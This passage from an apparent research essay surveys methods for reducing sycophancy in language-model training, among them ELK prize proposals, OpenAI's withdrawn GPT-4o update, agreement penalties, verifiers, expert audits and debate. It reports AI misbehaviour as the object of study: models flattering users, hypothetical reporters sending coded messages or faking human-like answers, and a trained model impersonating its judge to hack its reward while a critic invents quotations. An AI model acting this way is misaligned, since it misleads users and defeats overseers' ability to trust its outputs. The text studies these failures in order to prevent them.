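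The closest experiment to Theorem 5.2 is probably one by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They showed models a list of obvious claims marked true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) or that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). Both "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true" fit every example. The models then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

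The researchers repeated this at many points during the models' early training on text. The models moved back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, while their results on ordinary tests stayed stable. In a related test, a model saw sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, then a sum whose answer was not 4. The larger OLMo 3 model solved 81 percent of such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Larger models followed the right rule more often but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

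These models learned from examples in the prompt, without any training on ratings. But Wen and colleagues also gave the same further training in mathematics to two versions of one model, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3 percent on difficult science questions and the second 29.8 percent. The same data and procedure can carry over to other subjects differently depending on the starting model, and ordinary test results may not predict the difference.

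Together, the experiments make it likely that honesty will often carry over, at least when the model can easily identify the truth and nothing more noticeable competes with it. Theorem 5.2 is compatible with both this and the failures. To guarantee that honesty carries over, one would have to show that the training procedure favors the honest policy.

### Attempts to penalise the human simulator

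One way to create such a preference is to add a penalty for some feature that only the human simulator should have. Training then minimises

errors on rated questions + λ · penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters make no errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

Christiano and colleagues try several penalties and look for a counterexample to each. A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is huge and works with unfamiliar concepts, the dictionary could be larger than the model of human reasoning. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

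Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final output. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a careful thief who first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack has succeeded, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter penalised for waiting would answer "yes" at that point.

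The research group then invited the public to do better. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The main families of proposals, including some that won only an honourable mention or no award, were these:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
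| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The state differs between a real diamond and a faked one, even if the video doesn't | The simulator uses the state like dice, to choose among stories that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict human behaviour | The simulator contains a model of a person | A simulator with scrambled workings that nobody can adapt to another use |
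| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter sends coded messages through answers nobody can check, for example about the far side of the moon |
| Require similar situations to get similar answers | The simulator changes its answer abruptly once a screen moves too fast for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
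| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | The translator can ignore the video | Fewer facts may be needed to settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the state so that the video can't be recovered | The simulator needs the video | The compression may itself simulate a person and keep only what that person would believe |
| Alter the state to change one answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | The translator's answers depend on the predictor's real causes and effects | The reporter detects the alteration, reads it as a coded instruction and simulates what a person would say |
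| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each translator needs only a small update | A predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, for which a simulator is simpler |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model of human reasoning | An accurate description gets useful work back | The predictor describes an imaginary computer in the room and has the human model run its program |
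| Train on increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate | The sequence leads towards the truth | The reporter imitates an evaluator who is more careful than any in training but still fallible |

Winning a prize meant only that a proposal handled all the counterexamples the group had listed by then. The counterexamples are also hypothetical. The group looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a method if it finds a single possible failure, however unlikely. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. The Alignment Research Center itself doubts whether the counterexample to the compression proposal is computationally feasible. These proposals may therefore work well in practice, but none is guaranteed to.

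*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the last proposal. A model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily agreement swayed the evaluator. A label in the prompt indicated this suggestibility. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

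| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The middle of the range for s is 1, so if the values were spread evenly, a model without labels would earn the same average reward for correcting a wrong user as for agreeing. Training without labels left false agreement almost unchanged. With correct labels, the model could tell when correction earned more reward, but this reduced false agreement in only six of nine runs. In the other three, the model kept agreeing.

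The task was also easier than the one in the proposal. Whenever s was below 1, training already rewarded the model for correcting the user, and the reward program had the correct answer to every sum. The strict evaluator in the final test was harder to flatter than those in training, but it had no information that they lacked.

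## Cases where changing the weights does reduce flattery, and why

Changing the weights sometimes reduces flattery, even though no retuning can separate tied answers. In 2025, OpenAI ended a surge of flattery by going back to a model trained on an older mix of rewards. Researchers have also proposed a penalty on agreement and a rule that favours the less expected of two plausible answers. All of these use information besides the tied scores, though it isn't always obvious what that information is.

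### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

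Suppose a developer gives the thumbs signal a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w. Let d₁ be the primary signal's score for the honest answer minus its score for the flattering one, and let d₂ be the same difference for the thumbs signal. The combined reward then favours the honest answer by

D = (1 − w) · d₁ + w · d₂

In the antibiotics example, the base policy corrects the user in 30 percent of the cases where it either corrects or agrees. After training at β = 1, that share depends on both signals:

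| Weight on thumbs (w) | Primary favours correction, thumbs favour agreement (d₁ = 1, d₂ = −2) | Primary ties, thumbs favour agreement (d₁ = 0, d₂ = −2) | Both tie (d₁ = d₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 14% | 30% |

If both signals tie the answers, the weights make no difference. If the primary signal ties them, removing the thumbs signal undoes the damage but can't raise corrections above the 30 percent where they started. Training makes corrections more common only when the primary signal can tell the answers apart. (A negative weight on thumbs would also raise corrections here, but it would penalise true answers that users like.)

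OpenAI's account fits the first column. If it is right, the primary signal carried some information that the thumbs signal lacked. But the evidence is fairly thin. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data.

The account also explains why OpenAI missed the problem. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so behavior that the new reward encourages tends to score well. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

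In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. They gave this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. At the highest weight, users gave 28 percent more hearts, but the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. The model also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, apparently because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

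Han and colleagues found that the heart reward did poorly at separating factual answers from non-factual ones, and considered it useful only for tone. They didn't measure flattery, but lowering the weight on such a reward can make a model more truthful only to the extent that the other rewards separate those answers better.

Developers also need to be able to isolate a signal to turn it down. Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to agree was spread across the whole dataset of OLMo 3 comparisons. Filtering out the examples most responsible, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, didn't reduce sycophancy unless they removed a large part of the data.

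### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction meant to keep training from making the model agree with a user's false belief more often than the base policy does. Many policies meet this condition, including one that never agrees with users. To preserve the other benefits of training, they look among these for the policy closest in KL divergence to π_β, the best policy under the original reward.

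Their Theorem 6 states that there is exactly one such policy, and that it is the best policy under a corrected reward:

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y) · 1[ the user's belief in x is false ]

As before, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. The last factor is 1 if the user's belief is false and 0 if it is not. The size of the penalty is

λ*(x) = max{ 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

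where m₁ and m₀ are again the base policy's averages of e^(βr) for agreeing answers and for all others.

The formula follows from the earlier result that training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), and λ* is the value that makes the two averages equal. If m₁ is already smaller, no penalty is needed. The resulting policy is the closest one because it changes only how often the model agrees, and only as much as necessary. The proportions within the agreeing answers and within the rest stay the same.

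For the antibiotics prompt at β = 1, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 5.66, so the penalty is about 0.27, which lowers the reward for agreement from 2 to 1.73. After training, the model agrees 63 percent of the time and corrects the user 35 percent of the time, compared with 69 and 30 percent without the penalty. The penalty breaks the tie, but the model still flatters this user as often as it did before training. A developer who wants less flattery needs a larger penalty than the theorem's.

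The agreement detector A is a new input, but it gives the same result in our world as in one where antibiotics cure flu, because the texts are the same. Only the last factor differs between the two worlds, and anyone who can supply its value already knows whether the user is right.

Without that factor, the penalty also falls on agreement with users who are right. Take the user with flu and the user with a bacterial throat infection, who both believe that antibiotics will help them. Suppose the base policy and the rewards are the same for both prompts, and the developer sets the penalty to 2:

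| Penalty | Flu: contradicts the user (true) | Throat infection: agrees with the user (true) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 69% | 49% |
| Only where the user is wrong | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| On both prompts | 73% | 23% | 48% |

The penalty on both prompts reduces flattery as much as the targeted penalty does, but overall the model's answers are true no more often than without a penalty. If nine users in ten were wrong, the penalty on both prompts would raise the share of true answers from 34 to 68 percent. That gain would come from the developer's knowledge that most users are wrong, and the one user in ten who is right would get true answers less often.

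(Shapira and colleagues also derive what they call a global penalty. This is a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which is cheaper than computing one for each prompt. It still requires developers to know which beliefs are false.)

Something like the last row of the table happens in real models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions together with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted 21 percent of the suggestions that came from the user, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 percent of the suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent.

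Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly, so the researchers also compared each model with itself. They added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and in two open models they also altered the internal activity. The models then deferred less to users but also took less notice of trustworthy sources. The correlation between the two declines was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

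*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar problem. Training models to be sceptical of users could make them reject correct suggestions when tested on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. Models trained with the paper's own method, which aims to improve reasoning instead, accepted between 65 and 80 percent of valid corrections, depending on the model.

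Even a developer who knows which beliefs are false needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often only imply what they believe, and that an answer can support a belief through what it includes. Training against an imperfect detector may therefore teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction in training.

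Researchers had tried subtracting an agreement score before the theorem existed. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's internal activity to produce a sycophancy score S, and replaced the reward R with

R − λ · S

They then asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used best-of-N selection with N up to 32. With the original reward from the reward model UltraRM, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew. With the corrected reward, they followed it less. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced flattery without the correction and reduced it further with the correction.

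Some of the probe's training examples came from a survey of opinions, in which any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these gave a positive score to all agreement, even with the statement that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added film reviews whose tone was known, so that the labels could depend on whether the user was right. They labelled the model's agreement sycophantic if the user had misjudged the tone, for example by calling an enthusiastic review negative, and fine if the user was right. The test on poems can't show how well the probe learned this distinction, because liking a poem is neither true nor false.

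### Favouring the less expected answer

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who must choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the answer to a question and a quack who knows nothing about it. The judge wants to pick the expert, and both speakers want to be picked. The paper's main example is a person comparing two chatbots, only one of which has access to the information it needs.

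The answer is a number between −1 and 1, such as the correlation between drinking coffee and sleeping badly, and every value is equally likely. The judge's estimate of it is off by at most 0.5, with every error in that range equally likely. Suppose one speaker says 0.1 and the other says 0.7. If the judge's estimate is 0.9, then 0.1 is more than 0.5 away, so the judge knows that the other speaker is the expert. If the estimate is 0.4, both answers are plausible, and each speaker is equally likely to be the expert as long as the quack's guesses have the same distribution as the true answers.

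It would seem fair to settle such cases with a coin toss. But answers near the middle are more often plausible than extreme ones, so a coin toss rewards the quack for staying in the middle. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering. To remove the temptation, the judge has to favour the more extreme answer when both are plausible. Their formulas give these values:

| Quack's guess | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of being picked with a coin toss | Chance of being picked if plausible, under the new rule | Chance of being picked overall, under the new rule |
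|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

With a coin toss, the quack does best by always saying 0. Under the new rule, every guess has the same chance, so the quack has no reason to prefer the middle. The expert could try to exploit the rule by exaggerating, but exaggerated answers are more likely to be implausible. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert does best by telling the truth.

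The rule works because the speakers choose their answers before they know whether there will be a tie. An extreme answer fails the plausibility check more often, and the rule makes up for this by favouring it when it passes. In a tied case, the judge's chance of picking the expert is still 50 percent.

The benefit is fairly small in this example. The judge can rule out the quack's answer 58 percent of the time and is right in half of the remaining cases, so the judge is right 79 percent of the time overall. A judge who didn't notice that the quack always said 0, and always tossed a coin, would be right 75 percent of the time.

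Most of the judge's success therefore comes from having a rough idea of the answer. If that idea could be off by as much as 1, the judge would find the expert only 67 percent of the time. A judge with no idea would find every answer plausible and be right half the time. Hörner and Onuchic also prove that no other selection rule or form of debate could do better in their model, so the judge's private knowledge limits how often any method can find the expert. The rater in the antibiotics example has no such knowledge, and favouring the unexpected answer there would have the same effect as penalising all agreement.

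Pandering returns if the judge trusts one speaker more from the start. Suppose the judge thinks that speaker is 60 percent likely to be the expert. If the trusted speaker is actually the quack, their guesses stay between −0.67 and 0.67, while a less trusted quack uses the full range. A well-known chatbot that lacks the facts might therefore give safer answers than an unknown one.

The model has other equilibria, including one in which the speakers' answers carry no information and the judge picks at random. Hörner and Onuchic show that truth-telling is the best equilibrium for the judge, but they don't show that training would reach it. They ran no experiments on language models.

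### Which input differs between the two worlds?

These cases suggest a test for any proposed repair. For a tied prompt, the developer imagines two worlds with the same texts but different true answers, then looks for an input the repair feeds into training that differs between them. If there isn't one, the repair cannot favour the true answer on that prompt, although it may still make agreement rarer. If there is one, the repair might work, but the developer still has to check that the input favours the true answer.

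After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help when bad advice has visible consequences, such as a program that crashes a week later. It would probably do little for the user with the flu. Most people recover from flu anyway, so a user who took antibiotics might be just as satisfied whether or not antibiotics work against flu.

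For its next main model, OpenAI added a new signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. (OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports.)

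Whether this signal passes the test depends on the scorer. One with sound medical knowledge would penalize agreement only in the world where antibiotics don't cure flu. One that looked only for praise and eager agreement would give the same scores in both worlds. The system card doesn't say which kind OpenAI used. The improvement doesn't show which it was either, because a model could also have achieved it by agreeing less with everyone.

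Testing a repair for honesty means comparing two worlds in which the facts are the same but the model believes different things. A doctor's ratings pass the test for truth but fail this one, because the doctor gives an answer the same score whether or not the model believes it.

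## Adding information from outside the model

A repair can pass the test with two worlds and still fail to reduce flattery. A new signal, such as a second score that developers add to the ratings, has to meet three requirements:

1. On the tied prompts, it gives the honest and the flattering answer different scores.
2. The developer knows which of the two it favours.
3. Both of these stay true while the model trains on the signal.

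A fact-checking program that covers only capital cities fails the first requirement on the antibiotics prompt. If two groups of raters disagree about antibiotics and the developer can't tell which group is right, their ratings meet the first requirement but not the second. A check for a link to a medical guideline might initially meet both requirements, then fail the third once the model learns to put a link in every answer.

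For a check that pays 1 for an answer it marks true and 0 otherwise, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the first two requirements in one number:

J = P( check pays 1 | answer is true ) − P( check pays 1 | answer is false )

A check that is 80 percent accurate on true and false answers alike has a J of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A coin toss has a J of 0, and a check that is wrong more often than right has a negative J. Rad and colleagues analyse an idealised version of GRPO with no KL penalty, in which the share p of false answers changes at the rate

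dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, false answers disappear. If J is 0, their share doesn't change, and if J is negative, they replace the true answers. The researchers found the same boundary at 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The factor (1 − p)² means that no reward can help a model that never gives the true answer, because there is no true answer to reinforce.

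### When the weights begin to matter

Suppose the ratings favour flattery by 0.5, and a developer adds the 80 percent accurate check with a weight of w. On average the check adds 0.8w to a true answer and 0.2w to a false one. The combined reward favours the true answer only if 0.6w is greater than 0.5, so w has to be above about 0.83. With a smaller weight, training still makes flattery more common, though less than it would without the check.

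More generally, if a check picks the true answer out of two with probability q, the weight must exceed 0.5 / (2q − 1). The threshold is 0.56 for a check that is 95 percent accurate and 2.5 for one that is 60 percent accurate, and no weight is enough at 50 percent.

Passing the threshold doesn't make the model honest, because the base policy agrees with the user more than twice as often as it corrects them. It also matters whether the check makes new mistakes each time or always the same ones. For a base policy that corrects the user 30 percent of the time, training at β = 1 gives these shares of corrections:

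| Weight on the check | Random mistakes | Always wrong on the same 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.83 | 30% | 32% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

A large enough weight overcomes random mistakes in the check because they average out over many scored answers. When the mistakes are fixed, a larger weight does harm on the prompts where the check is wrong. At a weight of 2, the model corrects the user on those prompts only 3 percent of the time.

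### Answers that a program or a document can check

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts training questions by what can check the answers. A program can check a sum or a formal proof, and an environment can show whether an agent left a file or website in the right state. Many medical and safety questions require someone's judgment. Even when a program does the checking, code can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

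With documents, this kind of checking extends to ordinary factual questions. For *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected real users' questions and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a second model compared every answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, this cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, and the share of wrong short answers from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. When the researchers instead used an AI judge's score for general quality as the reward, false claims in long answers rose to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

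The model improved mainly by saying less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). On one set of questions about obscure facts, it answered "I don't know" 55 percent of the time. That answer contradicts no document, so it earns the same reward as a correct one. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model gave answers so short that they were of little use.

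Chen and colleagues didn't measure flattery, but their method should suit the antibiotics prompt, since a health agency's page would contradict the answer that agrees with the user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* offers more direct evidence. In it, two methods that rewarded the outcome reduced sycophancy much more than fine-tuning on example answers did.

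But if the saved pages don't mention the point in dispute, every answer earns 1 and the answers tie again. This will often happen with questions about a user's own business plan or marriage, and with claims about what the model itself did.

Checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Programs that compare a maths answer with a reference are right at least 99 percent of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers, often because of formatting. In general science, they reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. Rejecting correct answers slows training but doesn't reward false ones. Tests of computer code tend instead to accept incorrect code. An automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from one widely used benchmark.

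Random mistakes in the check seem to do fairly little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to write code reached a peak test score of 0.892 when the check wrongly accepted 5 percent of bad programs and rejected 5 percent of good ones. With both rates at 30 percent, the peak was 0.869. These are single runs, so the exact difference means little.

### Expert audits on a budget

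Experts can judge many kinds of answers that no program or document can settle, but they can check only a small number of them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 training prompts, 10 percent of which are tied, and can pay experts to check 1,000. If the developer picks the 1,000 at random, about 100 of them will be tied.

The developer could also flag prompts on which the reward gives almost the same score to answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. The developer doesn't need to know which answer is true to do this. If the flag is right half the time, auditing 1,000 flagged prompts will cover about 500 tied ones.

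That still leaves 9,500 tied prompts without an audit, so the results are useful mainly where many prompts share a pattern. For example, hundreds of users might believe that antibiotics cure some viral infection. If each check is 80 percent accurate, the formula for majority votes requires 17 independent checks to establish with 95 percent confidence which answer is right for the whole pattern. The formula is conservative, and an exact calculation gives 7. At 17 checks per pattern, the random audits could settle 5 patterns and the flagged ones 29.

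These figures depend heavily on the checks being independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, 17 judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise this above 2.3. A developer who asked 17 AI models about antibiotics would therefore learn much less than the calculation suggests.

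Some evidence suggests that targeting helps in training. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that reward a model for matching the majority of its own answers, which often makes its accuracy collapse. Correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented the collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Random audits are better for estimating how common flattery is overall. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a broad knowledge test, after grouping the questions by the model's confidence. Dividing the labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46, while a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8. I expect the same problem if a developer audits only flagged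 prompts and treats the result as typical. Random sampling can also find ties that the flag misses, so it should get part of the audit budget.

*Metric Match* (2026) explains how a small audit can also correct an automated judge's average. Suppose the judge marks 70 percent of all answers true, but in the audited sample it marks 71 percent true and experts mark 58 percent true. Subtracting the 13-point difference from 70 gives an estimate of 57 percent. This corrects the average but doesn't show which unaudited answers the judge got wrong, so it can't provide a reward for each of them.

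Audits don't help with questions on which experts are themselves ignorant, or on which they would need a record that nobody kept.

### Outcomes observed later

People who act on an answer sometimes find out later whether it was true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. They first trained the chatbot on ratings given right after each conversation. After this training, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, although none did.

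In their alternative, the customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the chatbot. A language model played the customer during training, but the researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
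| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

The first row shows a near tie in real human ratings. With about 100 people per chatbot, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.14, so the observed 0.05 is no evidence of a real difference. Yet one chatbot led people to much worse decisions. The later ratings separate the two by more than a point, with that chatbot rated lower.

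Real consequences take time, and it would be unethical to let people suffer some of them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes in training. They argue that this works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, as long as it isn't given the conversation. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by making things sound better than they are.

But a simulator can only supply facts it already has. In the shop, it had the true list of features. A simulator that assumed antibiotics cure flu would show the patient recovering quickly, and the flattering answer would earn the higher rating. Real outcomes don't have this problem, but they do little to separate honest answers from flattering ones when people do equally well either way, as most flu patients do. They don't help at all when a user asks about medieval history out of curiosity.

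The effect outside the shop was also modest. On a separate benchmark's sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the one trained on later ratings scored 0.667.

### Reasons for a rating

Asking raters why they preferred an answer takes less effort. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. A reward model can then predict every choice from colour alone, but a model that does so will prefer the small box if the colours are swapped. The reason "because it picks up the large box" would show that the rater chose by size.

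Their method represents each attempt by a list of numbers φ and each reason by a list ψ, and splits φ into two parts:

φ∥ = ( φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The first part, φ∥, lies along the reason, and the second, φ⊥, contains everything else. If the large red box is (1, 1), for size and redness, and the reason "large" is (1, 0), then φ∥ is (1, 0) and the redness is in φ⊥. Training makes the rater's choice depend on φ∥. One version also pushes the scores from φ⊥ to be equal for the two attempts. In simulated robot tasks where such coincidences changed between training and testing, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods.

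Nobody in that study trained a chatbot. The method would probably help where raters know the truth but some other feature of the data correlates with it, for instance if the corrections are always longer than the flattering answers. On the antibiotics prompt, the rater doesn't know the truth and so can't supply it. A rater who shares the user's mistake might even write "because it is correct" about the flattering answer.

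A rater's admission of ignorance could still help the developer find prompts to send to an expert. A comment such as "I couldn't tell which was right, so I chose the friendlier one" may be a better way to identify these prompts than a small difference in scores.

### Judges with the help of a critic

A judge who can't find the mistake in an answer may recognise it when someone points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model also played a critic, which agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

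In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

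Human judges might already share the user's mistake. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited some who did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten fairly obscure topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges began with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across the experiments.

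| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate, then hold a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Under the weighting formula, judges who are right 41.3 percent of the time have a J of −0.17, so adding their verdicts to the reward would make flattery more common at any weight. At 57.6 percent, J is 0.15, and their verdicts could outweigh ratings that favour flattery by 0.5 if their weight were above 3.3. The weighted vote would need a weight of only about 1.6.

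I wouldn't rely on these weights, though. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people. In a group that size, 57.6 percent is significantly better than 41.3 percent but not clearly better than guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

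None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts, so they don't address the third requirement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model playing "Alice" answered competition-style maths problems, and a weaker, fixed judge voted eight times on whether each answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played "Bob", who criticised the solution and received the remaining share.

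| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The more important results came after the peak. Without the critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 percent of her answers. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With the critic, both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy held up for much longer.

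This worked only because the researchers limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, he wrote at length, and the judge sided with him on almost every problem. When they weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, though giving Alice a chance to reply largely restored her accuracy. Using the true answers to train Bob to persuade the judge of the truth was possible but slow.

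All the problems had definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive or sycophantic one. A critic also can't expose a mistake it shares with the model it is critiquing.

### How the tie moves to harder questions

All these sources replace an ignorant evaluator with a better-informed one, but a better-informed evaluator still has gaps. Imagine 100 medical prompts on which the base policy flatters the user 70 percent of the time and corrects them otherwise. A doctor scores the correction higher by 1 on 90 of the prompts, but can't tell which answer is true on the other 10 and scores both the same. Training on the doctor's scores has this effect:

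| Strength of training | Flattering answers per 100 | Share of these that the doctor can't recognise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10% |
| β = 1 | 49 | 14% |
| β = 3 | 16 | 43% |
| β = 10 | 7 | 99.9% |

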